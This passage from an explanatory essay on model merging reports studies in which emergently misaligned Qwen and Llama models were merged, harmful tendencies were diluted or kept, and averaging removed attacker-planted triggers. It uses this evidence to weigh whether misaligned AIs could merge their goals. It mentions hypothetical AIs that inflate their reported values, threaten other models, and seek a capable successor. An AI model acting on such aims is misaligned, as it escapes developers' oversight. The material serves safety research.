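$$\text{merged} = \text{base} + (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_A + \lambda\,\Delta_B$$

Here $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the two sets of changes, and $\lambda$ is the second model's share of the mix.

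Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested what happens when one or both models are misaligned. They used models that other researchers had trained to give bad medical or risky financial advice. Although the training covered only one subject, these models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The table shows how much of this broad misalignment remained after merging versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5:

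| Second model's share of the mix | Second model also misaligned | Second model harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

Mixing two models that shared a flaw left it almost intact, while mixing a flawed model equally with a harmless one nearly eliminated the flaw. The results for a Llama model were similar. This suggests that a merger can blunt a flaw that only one party has, but does little when all parties share it.

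But merging reduced the narrow harm less than it reduced the broad misalignment. When the harmless model made up 40% of the mix, the merged Qwen model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. A developer who tested only for broad misalignment might wrongly conclude that merging had made the model safe.

Averaging can dilute safeguards too. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging safety-trained models with their base models lowered scores on a toxic-language test to about the base models' level, but barely changed scores on a hazardous-knowledge test. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), averaging can remove hidden triggers planted by an attacker, and averaging reward models makes them harder to exploit, but a merged model may also behave unsafely in ways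 that neither original did.

Merging two models in equal shares doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged a model trained to classify how harmful a request is with one trained to refuse manipulative requests. Training had changed the second model more, so some merging methods favored it, and the merged model tended to refuse broadly instead of recognizing degrees of harm. The paperclip AI gained influence in the same way when it reported ten points per paperclip. Zhou and Rodolà avoided the problem in their dilution tests by scaling the harmless model's changes to match the size of the other model's.

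A merged model may also lack abilities that come from training one model on both tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. A model trained on two such tasks at once discovered a secret word in 23.7% of cases, but no average of two separately trained models got above 12.6%. Two AIs that wanted a capable successor would probably have to train one for the combined goal, because averaging themselves might not produce the abilities that joint training would.

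### How far the comparison goes

The developers of these reward models wanted them all to approximate the same target, such as human preferences or correct answers, so averaging could cancel some of their errors. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer share no such target, so averaging their goals doesn't produce a better estimate of anything. The experiments are more relevant to a merger of AIs that developers tried to give human values, since each AI might have got those values wrong in a different way.

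Nobody in these experiments bargained over the weights. In Rentschler and Roberts's method, for example, an expert sets them in advance. A reward model has no disagreement point, and it can't hold out for a larger share, threaten the other models or change its preferences before bargaining begins.

Averaging parameters is even less like a values handshake. It mixes everything the models have learned, including knowledge and habits, and the averaged model need not maximize any weighted sum. Zhou and Rodolà also merged only *adapters*, small sets of changes added to an unchanged base model, so their results may not hold for averages of whole models.

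Finally, all these studies compare a combination with its individual members, not with several agents that each control some resources and can trade with, restrain or correct one another. They therefore give evidence on whether merging averages out errors, but not on whether the same AIs would have done less harm by staying separate.
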